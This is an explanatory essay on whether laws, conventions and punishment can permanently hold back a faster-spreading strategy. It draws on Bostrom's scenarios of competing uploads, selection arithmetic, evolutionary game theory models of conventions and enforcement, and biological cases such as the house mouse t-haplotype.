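# Can Social Institutions Permanently Block a Superior Strategy?

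## What would it mean for a society to block a superior strategy?

Some ways of living, producing and fighting spread faster than others. A firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, and an army with a better weapon tends to win land from armies without it. Evolutionary biologists call the resulting change in each practice's share "selection", and their reasoning applies to anything that multiplies by copying. Laws, customs and governments can work against selection, since a state may forbid a practice, tax it, or keep out the people who follow it. Biology, economic history and political theory all have some bearing on whether such measures can hold back a faster-spreading practice permanently or only delay it.

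The question matters most to people who think about the distant future, because competition can take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Guive Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and gives the spread of farming as a past example. Farming displaced foraging even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described two such futures in some detail in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

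### Bostrom's two scenarios

The scenario of the mindless outsourcers begins with uploading, a hypothetical technique for scanning a human brain and running it as software. Uploads can copy themselves. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic or one for managing one's personal life, and to connect modules that come from different people. Modules built to a common standard earn more because they work with more partners. Uploads that rent these modules get more done at lower cost than uploads that insist on doing their own arithmetic and making their own choices, so the latter lose out over time. The result may be a rich and intricate economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom concedes that the scenario assumes that combining modules from different minds is efficient. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, in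 which case roughly human-like minds would remain competitive. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

In the scenario Bostrom calls "all work and no fun", beings remain conscious but have no leisure. People dance, joke and fall in love because those dispositions helped their ancestors leave descendants, and nothing guarantees that they will keep helping. The most competitive life might be constant, repetitive labour to slightly improve some measure of output. Bostrom doubts the optimistic argument that art and play would stay useful in any society because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Many displays in nature serve mating, which software that copies itself doesn't need. Auditors could also certify a quality using fewer resources than a display would take to signal it. And many extravagant displays have little value in themselves,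 such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

Bostrom calls the losers in both stories eudaemonic agents, meaning beings that remain conscious and still do things they enjoy for their own sake. He argues that if undirected competition does lead to their defeat, only deliberate control over what competition rewards could prevent it. He does not predict that they will lose.

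### How a small advantage adds up

A strategy here is any heritable or copyable way of acting, whether its holder is a gene, a person, a firm, a state or a machine. The biologist Richard Dawkins defines a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He attributed longevity, fecundity and accurate copying to replicators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Genes meet that standard better than customs do, because people alter customs as they learn them. Some accounts of natural selection require only reproduction, not replicators. The dispute makes little difference to the arithmetic, which requires only that copies resemble their originals closely enough for a difference in growth to persist.

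Fitness is the rate at which a strategy multiplies in a given environment. Suppose that a population contains two strategies, A and B, and that A's growth rate exceeds B's by an amount *s* per generation. Biologists call *s* the selection coefficient, and *s* stays constant, as *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* points out, only under certain conditions, one of which is that the two types do not affect each other's growth. From a simple model of births and deaths, Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives an equation for *x*, the share of the population that follows A:

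d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x*(1 − *x*)

A spreads slowly while it is rare, because it has few carriers, and slowly again when it is nearly universal, because few followers of B remain to displace. Dividing both sides by *x*(1 − *x*) shows that the logarithm of the odds, ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], rises by *s* every generation, so the odds grow by a factor of e^*s*.

If *s* is 0.01, A takes about 1,380 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. Its odds must increase about a million-fold, and dividing the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, by *s* gives the number of generations. A holds less than 1 per cent of the population for the first 920 generations, so a society that reacts only to common practices would not react to it during that time. At 25 years per human generation, the whole process takes some 35,000 years, while software that copied itself once a day would need less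 than four years.

An advantage of 1 per cent is realistic for genes. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) tracked gene variants in the remains of 15,836 people and found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, with a median strength of 0.86 per cent. Advantages can be much larger. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated a 33.2 per cent advantage for the dark form of the peppered moth, which spread during the industrial revolution, according to *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*. After the air grew cleaner, the dark form became a disadvantage because of predation by birds, and a later estimate for 26 British locations put the mean disadvantage at 11.3 per cent. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analyses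 an experiment in which Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths near Cambridge. The dark moths, which were conspicuous on sootless bark, had about 9 per cent lower survival per day.

An institution can deliberately reverse A's advantage, as cleaner bark did with the moths. If it imposes a penalty *c* per generation on the followers of A, their net advantage becomes *s* − *c*, and A declines once *c* exceeds *s*. With *s* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.02, A falls from half the population to one in a million in the same 1,380 generations. Lapses in enforcement matter, however, because each generation's net advantage is added to the logarithm of A's odds. If the penalty is 0.03 but the courts apply it in only one generation out of four, it averages 0.0075, and A still grows at a quarter of its pace without the penalty.

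Public policy can also shift *s* without singling out any strategy. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) models a virus variant that infects as many people as its rivals but does so sooner. The variant gains on them while the epidemic grows and loses ground when it shrinks, and social distancing helps determine which happens. Consistent with the general idea that policy can shift *s*, *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* reports that measured selection among variants changed after British Columbia's "circuit breaker" restrictions of March 2021.

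Chance also matters when a strategy is rare. In Krug's model, a single carrier with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 1 per cent chance of founding a line that takes over, because most such lines die out. A society may therefore escape a superior strategy many times by luck, but after 70 independent appearances the chance that at least one has succeeded is about even. A penalty larger than *s* protects far better, because in a large population a strategy at a net disadvantage has practically no chance of taking over, however often it appears.

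All of these figures assume that *s* stays the same for hundreds of generations. In modern societies it rarely does, because technology changes before selection among institutions has had time to finish. Assadi offers this as one reason why so many seemingly uncompetitive practices survive, and gives the example of tighter restrictions on nuclear power than on fossil fuels. If innovation slowed, selection would have that time, so the survival of such practices over the past two centuries is weak evidence about the next two thousand years.

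### Superior under which institutions?

The claim that no society can permanently block an inherently superior strategy is true but empty if "inherently superior" means fittest under every possible institution. If some set of laws did block the strategy, that would show only that it wasn't superior in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a similar complaint about "survival of the fittest", that it only says organisms with more offspring have more offspring. The usual reply treats fitness as a propensity, a tendency to leave offspring that bad luck may defeat. It also defines fitness for a stated environment, so that *x* is fitter than *y* in *E*.

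For anyone who lives in a society, *E* includes the law and other people's attitudes. Bostrom therefore rejects describing institutional protection as help for the weak and unfit, because the way a society is set up partly determines who is weak. Probably no strategy would pass the test under every possible institution, since a confiscatory tax or a long prison term can make almost any practice unprofitable wherever the authorities can detect it. A practice that nobody could detect would come closest to passing.

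It is more useful to call a strategy superior if it would outgrow its rivals when no institution acted against it. Applying this definition means imagining away only the measures aimed at the strategy and keeping everything else, including the courts that enforce a low-cost firm's contracts. A society can certainly suppress a superior strategy in this sense for a time, but how long the measures can last is an open question. The answer depends partly on whether a society that adopts them can compete with societies that do not, which is why Bostrom thinks a single worldwide authority would eventually have to take on the task.

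A set of rivals may also have no best member. In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that competitiveness has no single metric, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Competition can also form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* cites examples from desert lizards and reef invertebrates, and describes a laboratory case with three strains of bacteria. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because it doesn't use resources to make the toxin, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because it doesn't use resources for resistance. Loops may arise over time as well as between contemporaries. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* compares this to the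 Penrose staircase, a drawing in which every step leads upward but the climber arrives back at the start.

Krug's equation gives each strategy a constant fitness, so the fittest one present always takes over and loops cannot occur. But real fitness often depends on which other strategies are present. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that in several combinations of strains, one strain's advantage over another differed by around 20 per cent from the value predicted by comparing each with a third. Complete loops, however, seem to be much less common. One study is titled *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, and *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* reports that loops made up between 0 and 0.3 per cent of all groups of three in some experimental communities of microbes. A society that wants to contain a strategy should therefore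 not expect to find a natural rival that will contain it. Where a loop does exist, careless blocking can backfire. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, banning C removes the only thing that kept A from eliminating B.

### Prevention, penalties and isolation

A society blocks a superior strategy when it uses social means to keep the strategy from arising or from growing beyond a small share. Carlsmith describes the options for dealing with a dangerously competitive value system in nearly the same terms.

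Prevention means keeping the number of carriers at zero. Bostrom thinks that advanced societies could nearly eliminate copying errors, for instance by checking every upload against the original before running it. But new strategies can also arise when people learn and change their minds, or when new combinations of modules behave in unforeseen ways. A society would have to ban all experiment and reorganisation to shut off these sources, which Bostrom regards as undesirable in itself. Even that would not be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure if it were to their advantage. He concludes that prevention can play only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

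Penalties leave the strategy in existence but lower its payoff, which raises *c* in the arithmetic above. A ban is the crudest version. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns and the eudaemonic type still thrives. Unlike prevention, penalties still work despite newcomers and mistakes, but someone must keep applying them for as long as the underlying advantage lasts.

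Isolation protects those who would lose to a superior strategy without changing the strategy or its payoff. An island with a strict quarantine is a simple case. Assadi discusses a more general one called defensive advantage, in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Local authorities could then ignore competitive pressure and run their affairs as they liked. The superior strategy would keep growing elsewhere, and how much that matters depends on what one means by losing.

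### Extinction, a shrinking share and "forever"

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which fitter rivals can outcompete a group. They may take its resources until it dies out, or the group may survive, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of the population and of total wealth falls towards zero. The group can even grow enormously while its share falls. Suppose two populations start at equal size, and one grows at 1 per cent per generation and the other at 2 per cent. After a thousand generations, the slower one has grown about 22,000-fold but makes up less than one part in 20,000 of the whole.

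Isolation can keep eudaemonic agents from going extinct, but it doesn't stop their share from shrinking. Bostrom holds that a vanishing share would still be a disaster, because the fitter agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. But he also allows that useful machines without any inner life might reduce that share while leaving eudaemonic agents with more resources in total. The two claims are consistent if the total matters rather than the share. A falling share then does harm if the newcomers take their wealth from a fixed stock that others could have used, but not if they create it.

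A strictly permanent block would never fail, and no stretch of history could show that an institution had that property. People usually have reason to want only an indefinite block, meaning one with no scheduled end that lasts as long as the outcome they care about depends on it. A ban on a weapon, for example, has lasted long enough if it holds until someone builds a reliable defence. Bostrom, by contrast, is concerned with the settlement of space and asks how a regime could enforce its laws for millions of years, which he regards as fundamentally a technical problem. The speed at which the strategy spreads also matters, because it determines how long a society has to repair a lapse. If the authorities stop enforcing a ban when the strategy makes up one in a million of the population, a strategy with an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,380 generations to reach half the population, while one with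 an advantage of 0.5 takes 28.

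## Can conventions and punishment keep a better strategy out, and for how long?

In the calculations so far, a superior strategy had the same advantage no matter how many people used it. Conventions work differently, because following one helps only if other people follow it too. Driving on the right, for example, is safe only where other drivers do the same. A better convention can therefore fail just because it starts out rare, even where no law forbids it.

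### Stability against a few newcomers

John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists the standard test for this kind of resistance in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). Write u(B, A) for what a follower of B earns on meeting a follower of A. Then B is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative A, either

u(B, B) > u(A, B), or

u(B, B) = u(A, B) and u(B, A) > u(A, A).

The first line covers newcomers who do worse against the majority than its members do against one another. Because newcomers are rare, they meet almost only members of the majority, so they dwindle. The second line covers newcomers who do exactly as well against the majority as its members do. The outcome then depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, and B is stable if its followers do better against newcomers than newcomers do against one another.

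Suppose two people each get a payoff of 2 when both follow an old convention, B, 3 when both follow a new one, A, and 0 when they follow different ones. A lone follower of A gets 0 while everyone else gets 2, so B is stable. A would also be stable if everyone followed it. When a share *x* of the population follows A and people meet at random, followers of A get 3*x* on average and followers of B get 2(1 − *x*), so A does better only when *x* exceeds 40 per cent. If these payoffs are growth rates, the constant *s* in Krug's equation becomes 5*x* − 2, which is negative below 40 per cent and positive above it.

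Whether A counts as superior depends on what counts as an institution. *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (Richerson and Henrich, 2012) defines institutions as "self-reinforcing, dynamically stable equilibria" that arise as people's norms come to fit together. By that definition, the old convention is an institution, and it blocks A without police or courts.

Newcomers can avoid the threshold by interacting mostly with one another. If a fraction *r* of the encounters that followers of A have are with other followers of A, a very small group of them earns about 3*r*, which exceeds 2 once *r* passes two-thirds. A sect or colony could grow from a handful of members this way.

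A government can also move the threshold. A penalty of *c* per encounter on followers of A raises the threshold to (2 + *c*)/5, so a penalty of 1 lifts it from 40 to 60 per cent, and a penalty above 3 makes A unprofitable even if everyone follows it. Once the penalty has driven A well below 40 per cent, the government can abolish it and the old convention will hold by itself. A single well-timed subsidy can likewise carry A past 40 per cent, after which the subsidy is no longer needed.

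Experiments give some support to this picture of inertia followed by abrupt change. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which many people stuck to an established convention despite clear incentives to deviate. But when incentives changed enough to make the old norm inefficient, group members coordinated on a new one, though some norms, such as taking turns, were harder to change than others.

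### Punishment can hold almost anything in place

Many superior strategies benefit even their first adopter. A fisherman who ignores a catch limit gains most when everyone else respects it. Mismatches won't hold back such a strategy, but other people can reduce its benefit by punishing whoever uses it. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups whose members interact repeatedly and can harm one another at some loss to themselves. They found that a "moralistic" strategy can be evolutionarily stable. Moralists follow a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish.

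Take a group of 50 moralists in which breaking the rule gains a member 3 per round. If each of the other 49 imposes a fine of 0.1, the offender loses 4.9 and ends up 1.9 worse off. A member who obeys the rule but declines to fine the offender saves, say, 0.2, but is also fined 4.9. Members therefore do best by obeying the rule and punishing offenders, whatever the rule requires, which is why the paper is titled "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". A group could use punishment to block an improvement as effectively as it blocks theft. Richerson and Henrich make the same point about reputation and signalling, which can also stabilise behaviour that hurts both individuals and their group.

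The result holds only if the combined harm from punishment exceeds the gain from the forbidden strategy, members can see who broke the rule and who failed to punish, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. Moralists must also already be common. With fines of 0.1, at least 31 of an offender's fellow members must punish to outweigh a gain of 3. A lone moralist among 49 offenders would lose 9.8 per round to fine each of them 0.1. Punishment therefore has its own participation threshold, and a block that has held for generations can collapse soon after participation falls below it.

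Bystanders have to punish violations as well as victims. It is not obvious why anyone should punish a wrong done to somebody else, and *The Evolution of Norms* treats this as the defining puzzle of social norms. The paper argues from a formal proof that such norms are necessary to stabilise behaviour in groups.

### Who pays for punishing?

People who obey the rule but leave punishment to others benefit from it without bearing the burden. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that when nobody punishes these people, punishment may spread at first if punishers personally gain more from it than they lose, but it levels off at a modest frequency. If punishers don't gain more than they lose, people who only comply have the advantage over those who also punish.

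Punishing shirkers creates a need for another level of punishment, since someone must then punish those who let the shirkers off. Henrich and Boyd argue that people's tendency to copy the majority can solve this problem. If 1 per cent of people fail at each level, one act in 100 calls for punishment, one in 10,000 also involves a failure to punish, and one in a million involves a failure to punish that failure. The advantage of shirking shrinks at each level, until even a weak tendency to conform outweighs it and stabilises the levels below.

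Another answer is that punishment can place little burden on the punisher. Richerson and Henrich cite models in which people refuse to help offenders in other dealings, which can save the punisher money. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which members punish only if enough others are willing to join in. Because the total burden of punishing an offender falls as more people share the work, punishment in this model can spread even when few people punish at first. People may also come to value a norm for its own sake. Richerson and Henrich suggest that this spares people from calculating the risk of getting caught each time, and it leaves fewer offenders to punish.

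Molho and colleagues describe experiments in which participants could move between a group with sanctions and one without. Most eventually chose the group with sanctions because payoffs there were higher, and then adopted its norm of punishing. But people do not always punish the behaviour that a reformer would want them to. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, discuss how some people punish those who contribute to the common good.

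A society can also fund enforcement collectively, but successful enforcement may undermine itself. *On the Coevolution of Cooperation and Social Institutions* (Salazar and Szentes, 2021) models random pairs of people who can cooperate or cheat. Each person gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The authorities monitor a fraction of these encounters and enforce cooperation in them. Strategic people cheat only when the authorities aren't watching, and they use up resources to find out when that is.

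Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each person a payoff of 1, cheating a cooperator gives 1.5, being cheated gives -1, mutual cheating gives 0, and spotting the monitors subtracts 0.2. The model then implies that monitoring just over 60 per cent of encounters keeps strategic people out of a fully cooperative population. Driving them out when nearly everyone is strategic takes more monitoring, over 80 per cent. But once everyone cooperates, monitoring has no immediate benefit, so a short-sighted society cuts it and strategic people return. Salazar and Szentes prove that such a society ends up with more cheating and more enforcement than if it had kept just enough monitoring to keep strategic people out. The result assumes that enforcement spending follows current conditions, so a society that fixed its enforcement budget in advance could avoid this outcome.

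### Waiting for a coincidence

Evolutionary stability concerns a few newcomers at a time. But people also make mistakes, experiment, or arrive without knowing the local rules, and sometimes many do so at once. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by H. Peyton Young, both model such deviations. In these models no convention lasts forever, so the useful question is what share of the time a population spends in each. A convention is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as the deviation rate approaches zero.

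Suppose that in each period of the game above, everyone chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, except that each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the other convention by mistake. In a group of ten that follows the old convention, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to make the new one attractive. This happens about once in 970 periods. A population of 100 needs 40 simultaneous mistakes, when the average is five per period. The expected wait is then about 1.6 × 10²⁵ periods, or tens of millions of times the age of the universe if each period lasts one second.

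Changing back is harder because people do better under the new convention. In the group of ten, seven people must make mistakes at the same time, which takes about 12 million periods on average. The group therefore spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time in the new convention, wherever it started. For 100 people, the same long-run prediction holds but has little practical meaning. Weidenholzer (2010) notes in the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that Kandori, Mailath and Rob saw this difficulty themselves and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard.

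The wait depends heavily on how much people experiment. For 100 people, raising the error rate from 5 to 20 per cent shortens it from 10²⁵ periods to about 280,000. An authority that wanted to preserve the old convention would therefore benefit greatly from discouraging experiments, even harmless ones.

James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed, as Weidenholzer explains, that the long-run result can reverse if people are more prone to error under one convention than the other. Suppose that followers of the old convention err only 0.25 per cent of the time, while followers of the new one still err 5 per cent of the time. The group of ten then takes about 120 million periods to leave the old convention and 12 million to leave the new one, so it spends roughly nine-tenths of its time in the old convention, which has the lower payoff.

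All these figures assume that people err independently, which makes conventions in large populations look more secure than they are. Forty people could instead agree to switch on the same day, so a very long waiting time shows only that a convention is safe from accidents, not from an organized movement. Molho and colleagues describe norm change as starting when enough people act against their immediate interest to reach a tipping point. After that, self-interest completes the change within the group, and other groups may copy it. They list collective action among the factors that help groups reach the tipping point.

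### When mistakes favour the poorer convention

Mistakes eventually lead to the better convention in the game discussed so far, but they may not in other games. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a stag earns 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes after hares earns 3 whatever the partner does. Everyone is better off if all hunt stags, but a hunter earns more on average from stags than from hares only if more than three-quarters of the others hunt stags.

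If ten hunters each make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end a stag-hunting convention, which happens about once every 87 periods. Ending a hare-hunting convention takes eight simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once every 620 million periods. The group will therefore spend almost all its time hunting hares, although every member would earn a third more from stags. Game theorists call hare hunting risk-dominant because it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in games with two such conventions and a large enough population, the risk-dominant one survives in the long run.

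So a better strategy can remain blocked even if nobody wants to block it, and a society that has adopted it may lose it through a short run of bad luck. However, the theorem depends on how people learn. Weidenholzer reports that models with random encounters can favour the convention with the higher payoff if people copy whoever has done best instead of working out a best reply. Freedom of movement can have the same effect, since people who dislike the local convention can leave for a place with a better one. When some people cannot move, both conventions may persist. Restrictions on migration could therefore protect an inferior convention for much longer than persuasion would.

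### Neighbours shorten the wait

The wait for 100 people is extremely long because each of them responds to the whole population. But most people deal mainly with colleagues, relatives and neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed how much this affects the wait, using a model in which players sit around a circle and interact only with those nearby.

The convention with a payoff of 3 replaces the one with a payoff of 2 much faster if each of the 100 people interacts only with one neighbour on either side. Someone whose neighbours use different conventions gets 3 from the new one and 2 from the old, so one neighbour using the new convention is enough to make them switch. If two adjacent people switch by mistake, each has a reason to stay with the new convention, and the people on either side then join them. At a 5 per cent error rate, such a pair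 appears about once in five periods. The new convention then spreads by one person at each end per period and reaches nearly everyone within about 50 more periods. With the same population and error rate, this took 10²⁵ periods when everyone interacted with everyone.

Only a risk-dominant convention spreads this way, so local interaction would also speed the collapse of stag hunting. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports a similar tendency in laboratory experiments, where players arranged around a circle with overlapping neighbourhoods settled on the better-paying convention less often than players in closed groups. Neighbourhood size made no difference in the long run.

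Other networks can slow the spread. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) describes Stephen Morris's 2000 analysis of infinite networks, in which contagion depends on how quickly a neighbourhood grows outward from its centre. Slow growth helps contagion because a community then has few links to outsiders compared with the links among its own members. Villages along a valley should therefore adopt a new convention sooner than a city whose residents have acquaintances everywhere. Morris also showed that a convention with a threshold above one half cannot spread by contagion from a finite group on any network, so a government can stop one with a modest penalty. In the example, any charge above 0.5 per encounter raises the new convention's threshold past one half and stops it spreading from neighbour to neighbour, although only a charge above 3 would make it unprofitable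 for everyone.

Intermediate steps also shorten the wait. Ellison (2000) showed in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* that change is faster when a population can pause at stable points along the way. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's illustration of a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much sooner if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive. Suppose a compromise convention in a population of 100 divides the 40 mistakes into two stages of 20. Even if the population is as likely to slip back from the compromise as to go on, the expected wait falls from 10²⁵ periods to about 30 million. A partial exemption can therefore weaken a ban more than slightly, because it may give the population such a stable point.

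### Invasion through neutral variants

The threat of retaliation keeps many agreements in place among people who meet repeatedly. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the victim scores 0. Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A population that uses it resists unconditional defectors, who gain once and then face retaliation.

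It is nevertheless not evolutionarily stable. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no strategy that prescribes a definite move in every situation passes Maynard Smith and Price's test if further rounds are likely enough. The problem comes from rival strategies that behave differently only in situations that never arise. Tit for two tats, for example, retaliates only after two defections in a row. Among tit-for-tat players it cooperates in every round, so it earns exactly what they do.

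A third strategy can break the tie between tit for tat and tit for two tats. Suppose a few players defect in the first round and play tit for tat thereafter. When tit for tat meets them, the two sides take turns retaliating, and it earns 25 points over ten rounds. Tit for two tats doesn't retaliate after a single defection, so it earns 27 and now has the advantage, although neither new strategy would have spread alone.

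Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen studied longer chains of this kind, called indirect invasions, in *In and Out of Equilibrium I* (2016). A neutral variant first spreads by chance, which then allows invasion by a strategy that the original population could have resisted. They showed that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe from indirect invasion when future rounds are likely enough, and their simulated populations moved in and out of cooperation.

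Cooperation can break down most simply through the spread of unconditional cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players they too are neutral, so their share drifts up and down at random. In games of ten rounds, a defector scores 14 against tit for tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else scores 30. Defectors therefore do better than the rest once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent of the population. In a population of 100, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have about a 2 per cent chance of reaching that share by drift.

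A large population gives much less protection against drift than against simultaneous mistakes. Doubling the population halves each neutral variant's chance of reaching 44 per cent, but twice as many variants appear. The time drift takes grows only roughly in proportion to the population's size, whereas the wait for simultaneous mistakes grows exponentially.

Universal defection is also open to indirect invasion. Players who defect first but would return cooperation behave just like unconditional defectors until someone cooperates with them. Once these players exceed about 6 per cent of the population, tit for tat can invade, again assuming ten rounds.

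Any block that works by deterrence can erode when nobody adopts the forbidden strategy. Citizens who would punish it then behave the same as citizens who wouldn't, so willingness to punish can disappear through random drift. If staying ready to punish lowers a citizen's payoff, as monitoring does in Salazar and Szentes's model, willingness will decline faster than by drift alone. Occasional offences can help prevent this decline. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can restore evolutionary stability in the repeated game, because they create situations in which players who retaliate and players who don't earn different payoffs. A law that the courts enforce a few times a year may therefore be more secure than one that nobody has broken in living memory.

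### A fixed list of strategies

The theorems assume that people respond to present conditions without planning ahead, apart from random mistakes, and that the payoffs never change. Their most important assumption is that the list of possible strategies is fixed. García and van Veelen allow every strategy that players could use in a repeated game, but the moves available in each round stay the same. A convention that is stable against every strategy on the list may still be displaced by one invented later.

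Weidenholzer describes an argument by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong that adding even a strategy worse than all the others can reverse the long-run result. In the example, the old convention has a payoff of 3 and is risk-dominant, and a better one has a payoff of 4. A third strategy harms everyone who meets it but harms followers of the old convention twice as much. Nobody would choose it deliberately, but if the harm is large enough, one person who tries it by mistake gives everyone else a reason to abandon the old convention. The population then stays with the better convention after the harmful strategy has gone. Weidenholzer proved that this cannot happen in a large population whose members interact only with near neighbours, since the damage stays local.

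Better strategies can also fail to catch on after they are invented. *Institutional Inertia and Institutional Change in an Expanding Normal-Form Game* (2013) reports simulations in which new strategies became available one after another, each with a higher payoff than the last if people coordinated on it. Several strategies usually ended up coexisting, but those with the highest payoffs were usually not among them. This result comes partly from the model's assumption that older strategies have a relative advantage whenever coordination fails.

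An invention that works with the old convention is a greater threat to it. Suppose someone invents an adapter that lets its users follow the old convention with people who still use it and the new one with each other, but reduces their payoff by 0.1 per encounter. A follower of the old convention always gets a payoff of 2. An adapter user gets 2 + *x* − 0.1, where *x* is the share of people with adapters, so the threshold falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. In the population of 100, with everyone still responding to everyone else and a 5 per cent error rate, the expected wait falls from 10²⁵ periods to about 35. A calculation made before the adapter existed would not have predicted this, because it would not have included the adapter among the possible strategies.

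## How do genomes, bodies and insect colonies hold back faster replicators?

Biology offers a harder test of blocking than a model with a fixed list of strategies, because new strategies have been arising in living things for billions of years. A gene can spread by reaching more than its share of offspring, a cell can spread by dividing faster than its neighbours, and a worker bee can spread her genes by laying her own eggs. Each strategy is superior inside the animal or colony where it arises but tends to harm that animal or colony. All three usually remain rare, in one case even after more than a million years.

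### A gene with a 90 per cent chance of inheritance

An animal inherits one version of most chromosomes from each parent and normally passes on either with equal probability. Biologists call a gene that is passed on more than half the time a meiotic driver. The best-known example is the t-haplotype, a group of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. In a male with one copy, it damages the tails of the sperm that lack it, so most of the sperm that reach an egg carry it. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring of fathers with one copy inherited the t-haplotype, compared with 51.8 per cent of 203 offspring of mothers with one copy.

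While the t-haplotype is rare, each copy leaves about 1.4 copies for every one that its rival leaves, because males with one copy pass it on 90 per cent of the time instead of the usual 50, while females pass it on at the usual rate. At that rate, it could go from one in a million to common in about 40 generations. It can't take over completely, because mice with two copies usually die before birth. The standard model predicts a balance at which two-thirds of adults have one copy. At that point, 60 per cent of sperm and a third of eggs contain the t-haplotype, so a fifth of embryos receive two copies and die. Two-thirds of the survivors have one copy, the same share as in their parents' generation.

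Wild mice have far fewer copies of the t-haplotype than this. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of carriers ranges from 0 to about 30 per cent. The gap has puzzled biologists for decades. The t-haplotype has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011).

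Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, followed mice in a barn for four and a half years. Of 3,126 newborns, 11.8 per cent carried the t-haplotype, and the share was falling, probably because females often mate with several males. A carrier has about as many offspring as other males when he is a female's only partner, but his damaged sperm do badly against another male's. In laboratory contests, carriers sired about 11 per cent of the offspring. Given that figure, the model predicts that the t-haplotype will die out if females mate with more than one male for over 58 per cent of litters. The estimate for the barn was 61 per cent, but the threshold could lie between 52 and 74 per cent, so the t-haplotype might persist there at a low level.

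This defence does not seem to have evolved in response to the t-haplotype. Female carriers in the barn were no more likely than other females to mate with several males, and the tendency was barely heritable. Genetic suppressors of the t-haplotype are also nearly absent from wild mice. The defence is thus probably a side effect of mating habits, and the t-haplotype could become common wherever females mated only once. Carriers may also avoid some of the competition by moving. *Selfish migrants* (Runge, Kokko and Lindholm, 2022) describes evidence that they are more likely than other mice to leave home.

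### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a more general defence. A gene that spreads at its carrier's expense harms nearly all the carrier's other genes, because they depend on it reproducing. There are so many of these other genes that a mutation in one of them will probably disable the harmful gene eventually, and natural selection will then favour that mutation. Leigh called this the parliament of genes, in which a majority with a common interest defeats a small "cabal".

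*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models genes called distorters, which gain by shifting a trait, such as the sex ratio of offspring, away from what is best for the animal. Suppose a distorter raises its chance of inheritance from 50 to 65 per cent but leaves its carrier with 10 per cent fewer offspring. It spreads because 1.3 × 0.9 is greater than 1. A gene that suppresses the distorter can then spread if it reduces the number of offspring by less than the distorter does, say by 2 per cent. Once suppressors are common, the distorter loses its advantage in inheritance and disappears.

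A distorter that reduced offspring by only 1 per cent would escape this suppressor, but it would do little damage. Scott and West found that stronger versions of a distorter tend to replace weaker ones until the harm is great enough for a suppressor to spread.

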